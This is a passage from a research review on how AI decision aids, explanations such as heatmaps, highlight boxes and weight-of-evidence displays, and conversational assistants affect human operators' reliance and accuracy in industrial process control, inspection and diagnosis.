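The developers built the aid around the three test faults, so the students saw mostly good advice, and nobody deliberately inserted wrong advice. The experiment therefore shows that students act faster with an aid designed for the fault they face, but it does not show what they do when the advice is wrong.

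### Aids that diagnose, advise or act

Experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system, fill part of this gap. The setting differs from a control room, but the job is similar. Participants monitor oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, which automatic controllers normally keep in range. When something breaks, such as a valve, they have to find the fault and manage the cabin until it is repaired. Time spent on a fault leaves less time for their side tasks.

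Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared working by hand with using three versions of an aid. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also told participants what to do, and the third also carried out the actions. Participants could check all three against the system's own readings.

People managed faults better with an aid, did better on the side tasks and reported a lower workload. How much they gained depended on how much the aid did. When participants had to go back to working without help, those whose aid had carried out the steps for them had difficulties that those given only diagnoses or advice did not. Perhaps people who carry out the steps themselves keep enough practice. But these participants had only recently learned the task, so the result is evidence of how a new skill weakens over a short period,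 not of how years of good advice would affect an experienced operator.

Over-reliance, by contrast, was not noticeably worse with advice than with a diagnosis alone. With either version of the aid, participants checked it too little, and some followed it when it was wrong. An experiment of this size could have missed a moderate difference, but the result counts against the idea that operators reason carefully until someone tells them what to do. Many stop checking once they have been given a cause, as Ung's students seem to have done with wrong diagnoses.

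The second experiment in the same paper followed how this carelessness develops. A failure of the aid affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct results did. The paper also distinguishes three ways of following wrong advice. Some people do not look at all the readings they need, some dismiss a reading that contradicts the aid, and some look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Displaying the evidence to the operator addresses only the first problem.

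### Training with an aid that fails

If failures make people more careful, trainers can expose them to some beforehand. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Their 24 participants used an earlier version of the same kind of simulation, with an aid that gave a diagnosis and advice. Some participants were only told that the aid could make mistakes, while others experienced its mistakes during training.

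The researchers counted the readings each person needed to verify the aid's output and how many of those the person opened. This is a better measure of over-reliance than a questionnaire, and it works even when the aid is right. Participants generally checked too few readings. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but still not enough.

Later, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The people who followed it tended to have checked very little. Some people who checked too little avoided the mistake, as one would expect, since a person who opens half of the necessary readings may happen to open the one that exposes the error.

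Plants could copy this training in a simulator without any risk to production. Before the experiment, Ung gave students the weaker kind of warning, telling them that the AI could make mistakes. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. An operator who sees three staged failures in training and then 500 correct recommendations at work may return to the old habit, so the training would probably have to be repeated. Trainers also need to avoid staging too many failures, because if half of the recommendations in training are wrong, operators may learn to reject an aid that is right 95 percent of the time.

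### Settings that depend on the weather and the machine

The formaldehyde aid has exact equations for a tank. Many factories have no such equations, and the right setting there depends on conditions such as the machine, the material and the weather, as it does on the chocolate line.

*IM-Chat*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), shows one way to provide it for injection moulding, in which a machine forces melted plastic into a mould. Operators inspect the parts and adjust the machine until the defects disappear. Experienced operators are retiring, and newer workers may not share a language with those who remain.

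An operator types a question in any language. A language model restates it in English, and a planning module splits it into smaller tasks. For each task, the system can search the internet, a troubleshooting table or the manufacturing manuals, or use a model trained on data from real moulding machines. A supervising module checks whether the results answer the question and triggers a new plan if they do not. The system then writes a short reply in the operator's language.

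The table and the manuals can supply general remedies, such as which setting to try first for a given defect. The trained model proposes numerical values for the machine settings based on conditions such as the temperature and humidity in the factory. The operator might get different settings for the same part on a humid summer afternoon than on a dry winter morning.

This makes the advice more specific. But its numbers come from past production, so unlike the formaldehyde aid's equations, they can reflect operators' habits instead of a setting's effect.

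Lee and colleagues tested the system with three OpenAI models on 100 tasks that needed one tool and 60 that needed several. Experts scored the answers for relevance and correctness, and a language model scored them too. The more capable models did better, especially on the harder tasks. All three models are now outdated, so a current model would probably score higher. The scores measure the answers, not whether operators who received them changed the right settings, noticed bad answers or produced fewer defective parts.

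### Asking a question or reading a dashboard

IM-Chat also lets people ask for information instead of looking it up. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, May 2026) tests this difference directly by comparing a conversational assistant based on a language model with an ordinary dashboard of charts and tables. The 134 participants were decision-makers in industry, but the paper presents them as managers, and they worked online with fixed data rather than running a machine.

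Each person used one of the two interfaces for three tasks of increasing complexity. The more complex the task, the more pieces of information a person had to find and combine to reach a decision.

| | Conversational assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived workload | Lower overall, with a smaller advantage on complex tasks | Higher overall |
| Completion time | Shorter on the simpler tasks | Roughly caught up as tasks became more complex |
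| Correct decisions | No consistent advantage | No consistent advantage |
| Willingness to use it as the only basis for later decisions | Not preferred | Not inferior to the assistant |

This is probably because a conversation gives one answer at a time, while a dashboard keeps everything in view. Someone who needs a single figure can ask for it, but comparing six figures means remembering the earlier answers or scrolling back. People who rated themselves as good with data did not reliably benefit more from either interface.

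This suggests that operators should use conversation to look up single facts, such as the usual remedy for a defect, and keep the trend charts for diagnosis. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two. The study used fixed data, which limits how far the result applies to a control room, where an answer may be out of date by the time the operator has read it. The study also asked people whether they would rely on the interface but did not observe whether they did, and intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

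### Saved time against lost checks

The case for recommending actions is strongest when a process changes quickly. In the nitrogen failure, students with the aid made the correct adjustment more than three minutes sooner, which could save a tank. For a pulp digester with a four-hour forecast, acting three minutes sooner has almost no benefit, and a wrong adjustment can spoil hours of pulp.

An invented example shows how the accuracy that advice needs can depend on the time operators have. In a fast plant, suppose operators without advice deal correctly with 70 of 100 faults, because they often run out of time. With correct advice they deal with 90, and with wrong advice 30. Advice then helps if it is right more than two thirds of the time. In a slow plant, operators have more time and get 90 of 100 right without help. Correct advice raises this to 95, and wrong advice lowers it to 50. Advice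 must then be right about 89 percent of the time to match what operators achieve without it.

The objection that advice removes the reasoning by which people catch errors is only partly supported. In AutoCAMS, participants checked a diagnosis alone about as poorly as they checked advice, so withholding the advice would not have made them check more carefully. However, advice does remove the step of choosing an action, during which an operator given a wrong diagnosis may notice a problem.

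Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose using the aid when time is short and the written procedures otherwise. Amazu and colleagues propose hiding the advice until the operator asks for it. This would protect the operator's own reasoning but lose some of the time saved, because part of that saving probably comes from the aid's early message. Several participants also overlooked advice that was on the screen, so some operators might not ask in time.

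The aid could also keep giving advice but make it easier to test. The formaldehyde aid corrected its first diagnosis of the nitrogen failure because the flow did not rise as expected. An operator could do the same if the message included the expected result: "Set the nitrogen flow to 5.6. If it has not risen within ten seconds, the supply has failed." The influence diagram already calculates such forecasts, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "What If" display that would show the consequences of an action. The display would also help operators like the participants who gave up on good advice because they could not see whether it was working.

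## Experiments that compare predictions with and without an explanation

The experiment with the formaldehyde aid could not show which of the aid's features saved time. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving all participants the same prediction but explaining it to only some of them. If the two groups' results differ by more than chance would produce, the explanation is the likely cause.

Most industrial experiments of this kind deal with inspection or maintenance. These tasks resemble process control in that a person has to judge whether software has detected a real fault, but the decisions have no delayed effects. Rejecting one circuit board doesn't alter the next, whereas adding alkali changes the pulp for hours. The experiments can therefore show whether an explanation helps people judge a prediction, but not whether it helps them adjust a process that responds much later.

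### Heatmaps for circuit-board inspectors

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience and knew the products. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Everyone saw a reference picture of a faultless board and an image-recognition model's quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggested a defect. The workers knew that the software could be wrong, but not how often.

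The researchers randomly assigned about half of the workers to also see a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the areas where the image differs from a faultless board. They later ran a similar experiment online with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of good items that people passed and the share of faulty items that they caught.

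| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the software alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

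Experienced workers who used the software without the heatmap did worse than the software would have done alone. Of those who saw the heatmap, 73 percent did better than the software. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

Most of the gain came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions. The software's accuracy rates imply that it missed 2 of the 28 defects and wrongly flagged 3 of the 172 good boards, so it was right about 195 boards. Workers who saw only the score overruled about 13 of those 195 predictions, while workers with the heatmap overruled about 3. The heatmap shows inspectors where to look for a defect. Without it, an inspector who sees a low score and can't find the defect may well approve the board.

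The result for wrong predictions comes from the same five boards for every worker. The percentages are consistent with workers correctly overruling 126 of 130 wrong predictions with the heatmap and 95 of 110 without it. The difference is clear, but five other errors might have been harder to spot. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of such errors. If a heatmap marks a speck of dust, an inspector can see at once that the board is fine.

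As in the alarm experiments, faults were more common than in normal work, with 14 percent of the boards defective. If only 1 percent were defective, nearly two thirds of the software's flags would be false, compared with 3 of 29 in the experiment. A quick way to dismiss false alarms would be more useful on such a line, but inspectors might also dismiss real defects because of the cry-wolf effect.

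In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers and by 6.3 points for people recruited online who had no factory experience. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered less than the researchers expected. They thought the heatmap would work by letting experts compare the software's reasoning with their own knowledge, but anyone can compare a marked spot with a picture of a faultless board.

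They also stress that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's perspective, because the score is the same. But it does show the inspector where the suspected defect is. Similarly, operators at the Boxberg power station valued the ring chart because it showed them where to send a colleague.

### More selective or merely more willing

With a heatmap, the radiologists followed more of the correct predictions but also more of the wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues did not report whether the second difference was statistically significant. They attribute the benefit partly to experts overruling more wrong predictions, but only the factory workers did so.

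Two measures from signal detection theory separate these effects. One is sensitivity, as in Wiczorek and Meyer's inspection task, here applied to telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The other is bias, a person's general inclination to follow predictions of either kind:

sensitivity = z(correct predictions followed) − z(wrong predictions followed)

bias towards following = ½ × [z(correct predictions followed) + z(wrong predictions followed)]

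Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

Based on the group averages, the factory workers' sensitivity rose from about 2.6 to 4.1 with the heatmap, while their bias stayed at about 0.2. The radiologists' sensitivity hardly changed, from about 0.8 to 0.9, but their bias rose from about 0.20 to 0.45. The heatmap made the factory workers more selective, but it mainly made the radiologists more willing to follow the software.

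The radiologists still made fewer errors overall, because the software was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. With less accurate software, the same shift could have made them worse. They found 90.4 percent of the lesions with or without the heatmap, well above the 71.4 percent that the software found alone. They improved because they wrongly suspected lesions in fewer healthy patients.

### Highlights in the wrong place

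The Siemens software was usually right, so the experiment shows little about what happens when an explanation misleads. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated the software so that they could choose its mistakes. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty in a photograph of a chocolate mould with 81 bars. Before each image, a message gave the software's judgement. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the software judged the mould faulty.

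The experiment ran twice, with 30 people from a university participant pool each time. The first version used six kinds of fault, some much easier to see than others. The second used only fractures, the hardest kind, and evened out the lighting. The table shows the error rates in the second version.

| Situation | Share of images | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
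| Fault present, software flags it, box on the fault | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, software flags it, box on an intact bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, software misses it, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, software passes the mould, no box | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, software flags the mould, box on an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. A well-placed box nearly eliminated errors, and a misplaced one almost doubled them. Misplaced boxes also raised errors in the first version, from 17 to 27 percent.

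Across all images, the boxes cut errors from 24.3 to 12.5 percent and the average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But these averages depend on how often the box is in the right place. For moulds with a real fault that the software flagged, a correct box prevented 31 errors per 100 decisions and a misplaced one added 25. The boxes would therefore have reduced missed faults if at least 45 percent of them were correct. That figure applies only to this task, not to sensor data, where the reading with the largest error is often not where the fault is.

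Eye tracking showed why people missed the faults. When the box was misplaced, participants looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had only the verdict. They looked at the real fault in 54 percent of these images, compared with 75 percent with the verdict alone. Most had checked the box rather than following the software blindly, but they found an intact bar and concluded too soon that the whole mould was fine. Participants varied widely in how long they kept searching.

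The same habit helped them when the software raised a false alarm. They looked at the box, saw an intact bar and passed the mould a second sooner, without making more errors. At first, a false alarm looks the same to participants as a misplaced box. They can only tell the two apart by searching the other bars, and the box made them less likely to do so.

Researchers have found similar effects of visual cues in mammography, airport luggage screening and military surveillance. Müller and colleagues conclude from this literature that the cues that help most also do the most harm when they are wrong. Reliable cues lead people to search less. A full circle around a possible tumour helped readers more than a broken one if the tumour was inside, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. In one mammography study, cues improved the performance of weaker readers and lowered that of the best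 ones.

The explanation method can also highlight the wrong place even when the prediction is right. Müller and colleagues note that different methods can highlight very different areas for the same image classifier. Similarly, SHAP and integrated gradients highlighted different equipment for the same fault in the Tennessee Eastman process. Operators who find nothing wrong with the highlighted equipment might then dismiss a real fault.

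### Explaining a diagnosis from sensor readings

With images, people have the advantage of seeing the evidence directly. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) tested explanations of sensor data, which is closer to an operator's work. The 24 participants were chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in process operations. They judged whether a valve, a pump or a cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing.

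Each student made 48 judgments, always with the software's estimate on the screen. In some blocks they also saw feature weights for the five sensor values behind the estimate, in others the if-then decision rules behind it, and in others both. In eight cases the researchers made the estimate wrong by having the software use the wrong sensors or give them the wrong weights.

None of the explanations significantly affected correct judgments, the following of correct estimates or the rejection of wrong ones. They also did not significantly change trust, workload or response time.

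The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Each student saw only two wrong estimates with each display, so there were 48 chances in all to reject one. With feature weights, the odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high as without an explanation, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The explanations may also have been of little use in this task. The researchers had trained the students to work out the state themselves by reading five values from graphs, comparing each with a threshold and averaging the resulting probabilities. A display of weights could show that the software had used the wrong sensor, but the students still had to do the whole calculation to find the right answer.

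Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson (2023), from the same university, got a better result with a different kind of explanation. Their 24 participants also diagnosed the components of a hydraulic system with software that was sometimes wrong. They used a basic display, one with normative explanations, and one with both normative and contrastive explanations. A normative explanation shows what the predicted state normally looks like, and a contrastive one shows how it differs from another possible state. If the software predicts that a cooler is failing, for example, the display might show today's readings next to those typical of a failing cooler, and then the readings typical of a cooler with a minor fault.

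Gentile reports in *Publications*, a list with short summaries, that people decided faster and reported lower workload when given normative explanations. Adding contrastive explanations also improved their ability to distinguish correct estimates from wrong ones. This is a gain in sensitivity, in signal detection terms, so a greater willingness to accept the software's estimates can't explain it. The experiment doesn't show what contrastive explanations would do alone, because they were always shown with normative ones.

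A follow-up with another 24 people added counterfactual explanations, and participants raised fewer false alarms. They may also have decided faster and had a lower workload, but Gentile advises caution about these results. A third layer of explanation brought only a minor improvement and repeated much of what the first two covered. According to the University of Toronto's project page, *Human-AI Interaction*, researchers still don't agree on which explanations help people who use such systems, or whether any do.

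### Shapley values and chip yields

*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) reports a field experiment at a semiconductor manufacturer that measured the effect on production, which most of these studies leave out. The researchers modelled the yield of a transistor chip, meaning the share of chips that work, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each production step mattered. They then selected improvements for the most important steps. With these changes, yield losses were 21.7 percent lower than the sample average. For example, if an average of 10 percent of chips were faulty, about 7.8 percent would be faulty with the changes.

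Shapley values describe a model and are not evidence of causes, so the field experiment was essential. The Shapley values suggested which steps to change, and the production run showed whether changing them worked. Process engineers can work this way because they may have weeks to test a change, but an operator who must act within hours can't run a trial first.

The study also did not compare people with and without explanations. Experienced engineers might have chosen some of the same changes from their own knowledge or from simpler statistics. Nor did the study test whether an operator who saw such scores during a shift would make better adjustments, and the mistakes of the operators at the copper mine and pulp mill give reason to doubt it.

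### Pooled results from other fields

Larger reviews find less benefit from explanations than the Siemens experiment did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people made better decisions with explained predictions than with no AI, but found no difference between explained and unexplained predictions. Researchers who compare explained predictions only with unaided work can therefore mistake a benefit of the prediction for a benefit of the explanation.

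Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations did not significantly change this. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. The Siemens workers without heatmaps fit the second pattern, but those with heatmaps did not.

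A review that reports only an average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In the second chocolate experiment, the boxes nearly eliminated one kind of error and almost doubled another. Yet the average error rate over the five situations, weighted equally, was 23.2 percent with the boxes and 23.5 percent without them.

The effect of an explanation also depends on its type. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that feature-based explanations did not improve decisions and increased over-reliance, while example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones. This matches the hydraulic experiments, in which feature weights had no clear effect and comparisons with typical states helped. Zelun Tony Zhang, in a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, found that common feature-based explanations did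 not prevent over-reliance among lay people on simple tasks. They relied too much on the AI especially when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. Both conditions would apply to an operator who faces a new and confusing fault after years of good advice from the AI.

The evidence on contrastive explanations is less settled than Gentile's summary might suggest. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) report that psychologists widely regard contrastive and selective explanations as natural, but that studies of them have produced inconsistent findings.

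### Checking the prediction against the object

Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps when it lets a person check the prediction quickly, which could reconcile these results. In their view, most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but don't help the person tell whether the answer is right, and so rarely improve decisions.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it. When a maze was hard and an explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. When the maze was easy, the explanation made little difference.

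The industrial and medical experiments mostly fit this pattern.

| Explanation | How a person can check the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap on a circuit board | Compare the marked spot with the reference picture | Better decisions, more wrong predictions overruled |
| Heatmap on an X-ray | Look at the marked area, which may still be ambiguous | Better decisions, but no more wrong predictions overruled |
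| Box on the faulty chocolate bar | Look at one bar instead of 81 | Far fewer errors |
| Box on an intact bar, fault elsewhere | Search the other 80 bars | Many more errors |
| Feature weights for a hydraulic component | Repeat the whole calculation | No significant effect |
| Typical readings for the predicted state and another state | Compare today's readings with both sets | Better at distinguishing correct estimates from wrong ones |

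The X-ray case is the most instructive for process control. A radiologist can look at the marked area immediately, but looking may not settle whether a shadow is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues mention that a suspicious X-ray can lead to a further scan, but nobody in the experiment could order one. The heatmap made the radiologists more inclined to agree with the prediction without making them much better at detecting errors. It seems that the location an explanation marks must also contain something that settles the question.

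This interpretation was made after the results were known, and the experiments differed in many other ways, including how accurate the software was and how difficult the task was without it. The maze studies are better evidence for the principle because they deliberately varied how much effort checking took, but their participants were solving puzzles rather than controlling an industrial process.

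In the chocolate experiments, a box made it easy to check whether one bar was faulty, but the inspector had to decide whether any of the 81 bars was. People checked the one bar and treated the result as the answer for all 81. An explanation that is easy to check can therefore still mislead people if the check covers only part of the decision.

A control-room operator often cannot inspect the object a prediction is about. When software forecasts that Kappa will be 34 in four hours, the operator cannot measure that pulp yet and can check only the forecast's inputs, by taking a laboratory sample or comparing two thermometers. An explanation could make these checks easier by naming the reading that affects the forecast most and a second instrument that should agree with it. But if the thermometers agree, the operator might accept the forecast without considering that the chips are wetter than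 usual, much as participants passed a mould after finding one intact bar.

Operators can check the software's output more easily in diagnosis than in forecasting. If the software identifies a sticking steam valve as the cause, someone can inspect the valve, and if it identifies a pump, the operator can read the level in the drum. The alarms that students could highlight in Ung's experiment did not allow this kind of check.

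### Evidence for and against the operator's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, doubts that better justifications will solve the problem. He argues that most decision aids recommend one answer and then explain why it is right, which fixes people's attention on that answer and takes control away from them. He considers even explanations of why the software rejected an alternative a form of persuasion, because they never include reasons the alternative might be correct.

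He proposes that the software should usually withhold its recommendation. It could instead narrow the options to a few plausible ones, let the person choose which to examine, and show the evidence for and against each one chosen. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories, and the screen highlights three. When the doctor selects one, a type of skin cancer, the display lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against.

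Miller bases this on research showing that experts tend to form an idea quickly and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who stuck to their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A control-room operator who suspects a sticking valve and then looks for a reading that would rule it out would be doing the same.

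The software needs a way to calculate which evidence counts for what. One method that Miller mentions is weight of evidence, which Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted from information theory:

weight of evidence = log [ P(reading, if the hypothesis is true) / P(reading, if the alternative is true) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight near zero means the reading doesn't help to decide. In the distillation column example, the top tray is hot, and the pressure and the level in the reflux drum are high. The operator suspects the pump and wants to compare this with a loss of cooling water. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10.

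| Reading | Probability if the pump is failing | Probability if cooling water is lost | Weight for the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tray hot | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Column pressure high | 80% | 90% | −0.05 |
| Reflux drum level high | 90% | 5% | +1.26 |

The weights add up to about 1.2, which makes the pump 16 times as likely as the cooling water if both were equally likely beforehand. Almost all of this comes from the drum level. An operator who saw the table would know to check that reading, because a stuck level sensor would remove nearly all the evidence for the pump.

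Adding the weights is correct only if the readings are independent once the fault is known. In a real column they are not, because a single loss of cooling raises one temperature after another. Software that counted each temperature separately would overstate the evidence, so the developers would have to treat linked readings as a group.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal in *Towards the New XAI*, using weights of evidence for and against each hypothesis. Participants made more accurate decisions with this approach than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied less on the software's answer. Under-reliance rose slightly, though, because people who get no recommendation will sometimes reject the answer the software would correctly have given. Participants were not tested in a plant and did not have to choose an adjustment.

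Software can also predict which answer a person would probably choose and explain how its recommendation differs. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Compared with explanations that only justified the recommendation, these explanations improved people's ability to make such decisions on their own, and their decisions with the software were no less accurate. Plants that are losing experienced operators might value that skill as much as the immediate decision. But the software would need good information about what operators tend to get wrong, which few plants record.

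Miller acknowledges that his approach has weaknesses. People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and considering several hypotheses takes more mental effort than accepting one answer. When he described the two styles to more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred an adviser who announces an answer and defends it. But in an earlier experiment he cites, people disliked the designs that made them think before seeing the AI's recommendation, even though these designs slightly reduced over-reliance. People's preferences may be different when they have to make a hard decision than when they only imagine one.

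He therefore limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, for which a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. A digester operator with a four-hour forecast meets these conditions. An operator in an alarm flood may not, and an inspector with ten seconds for each circuit board does not.
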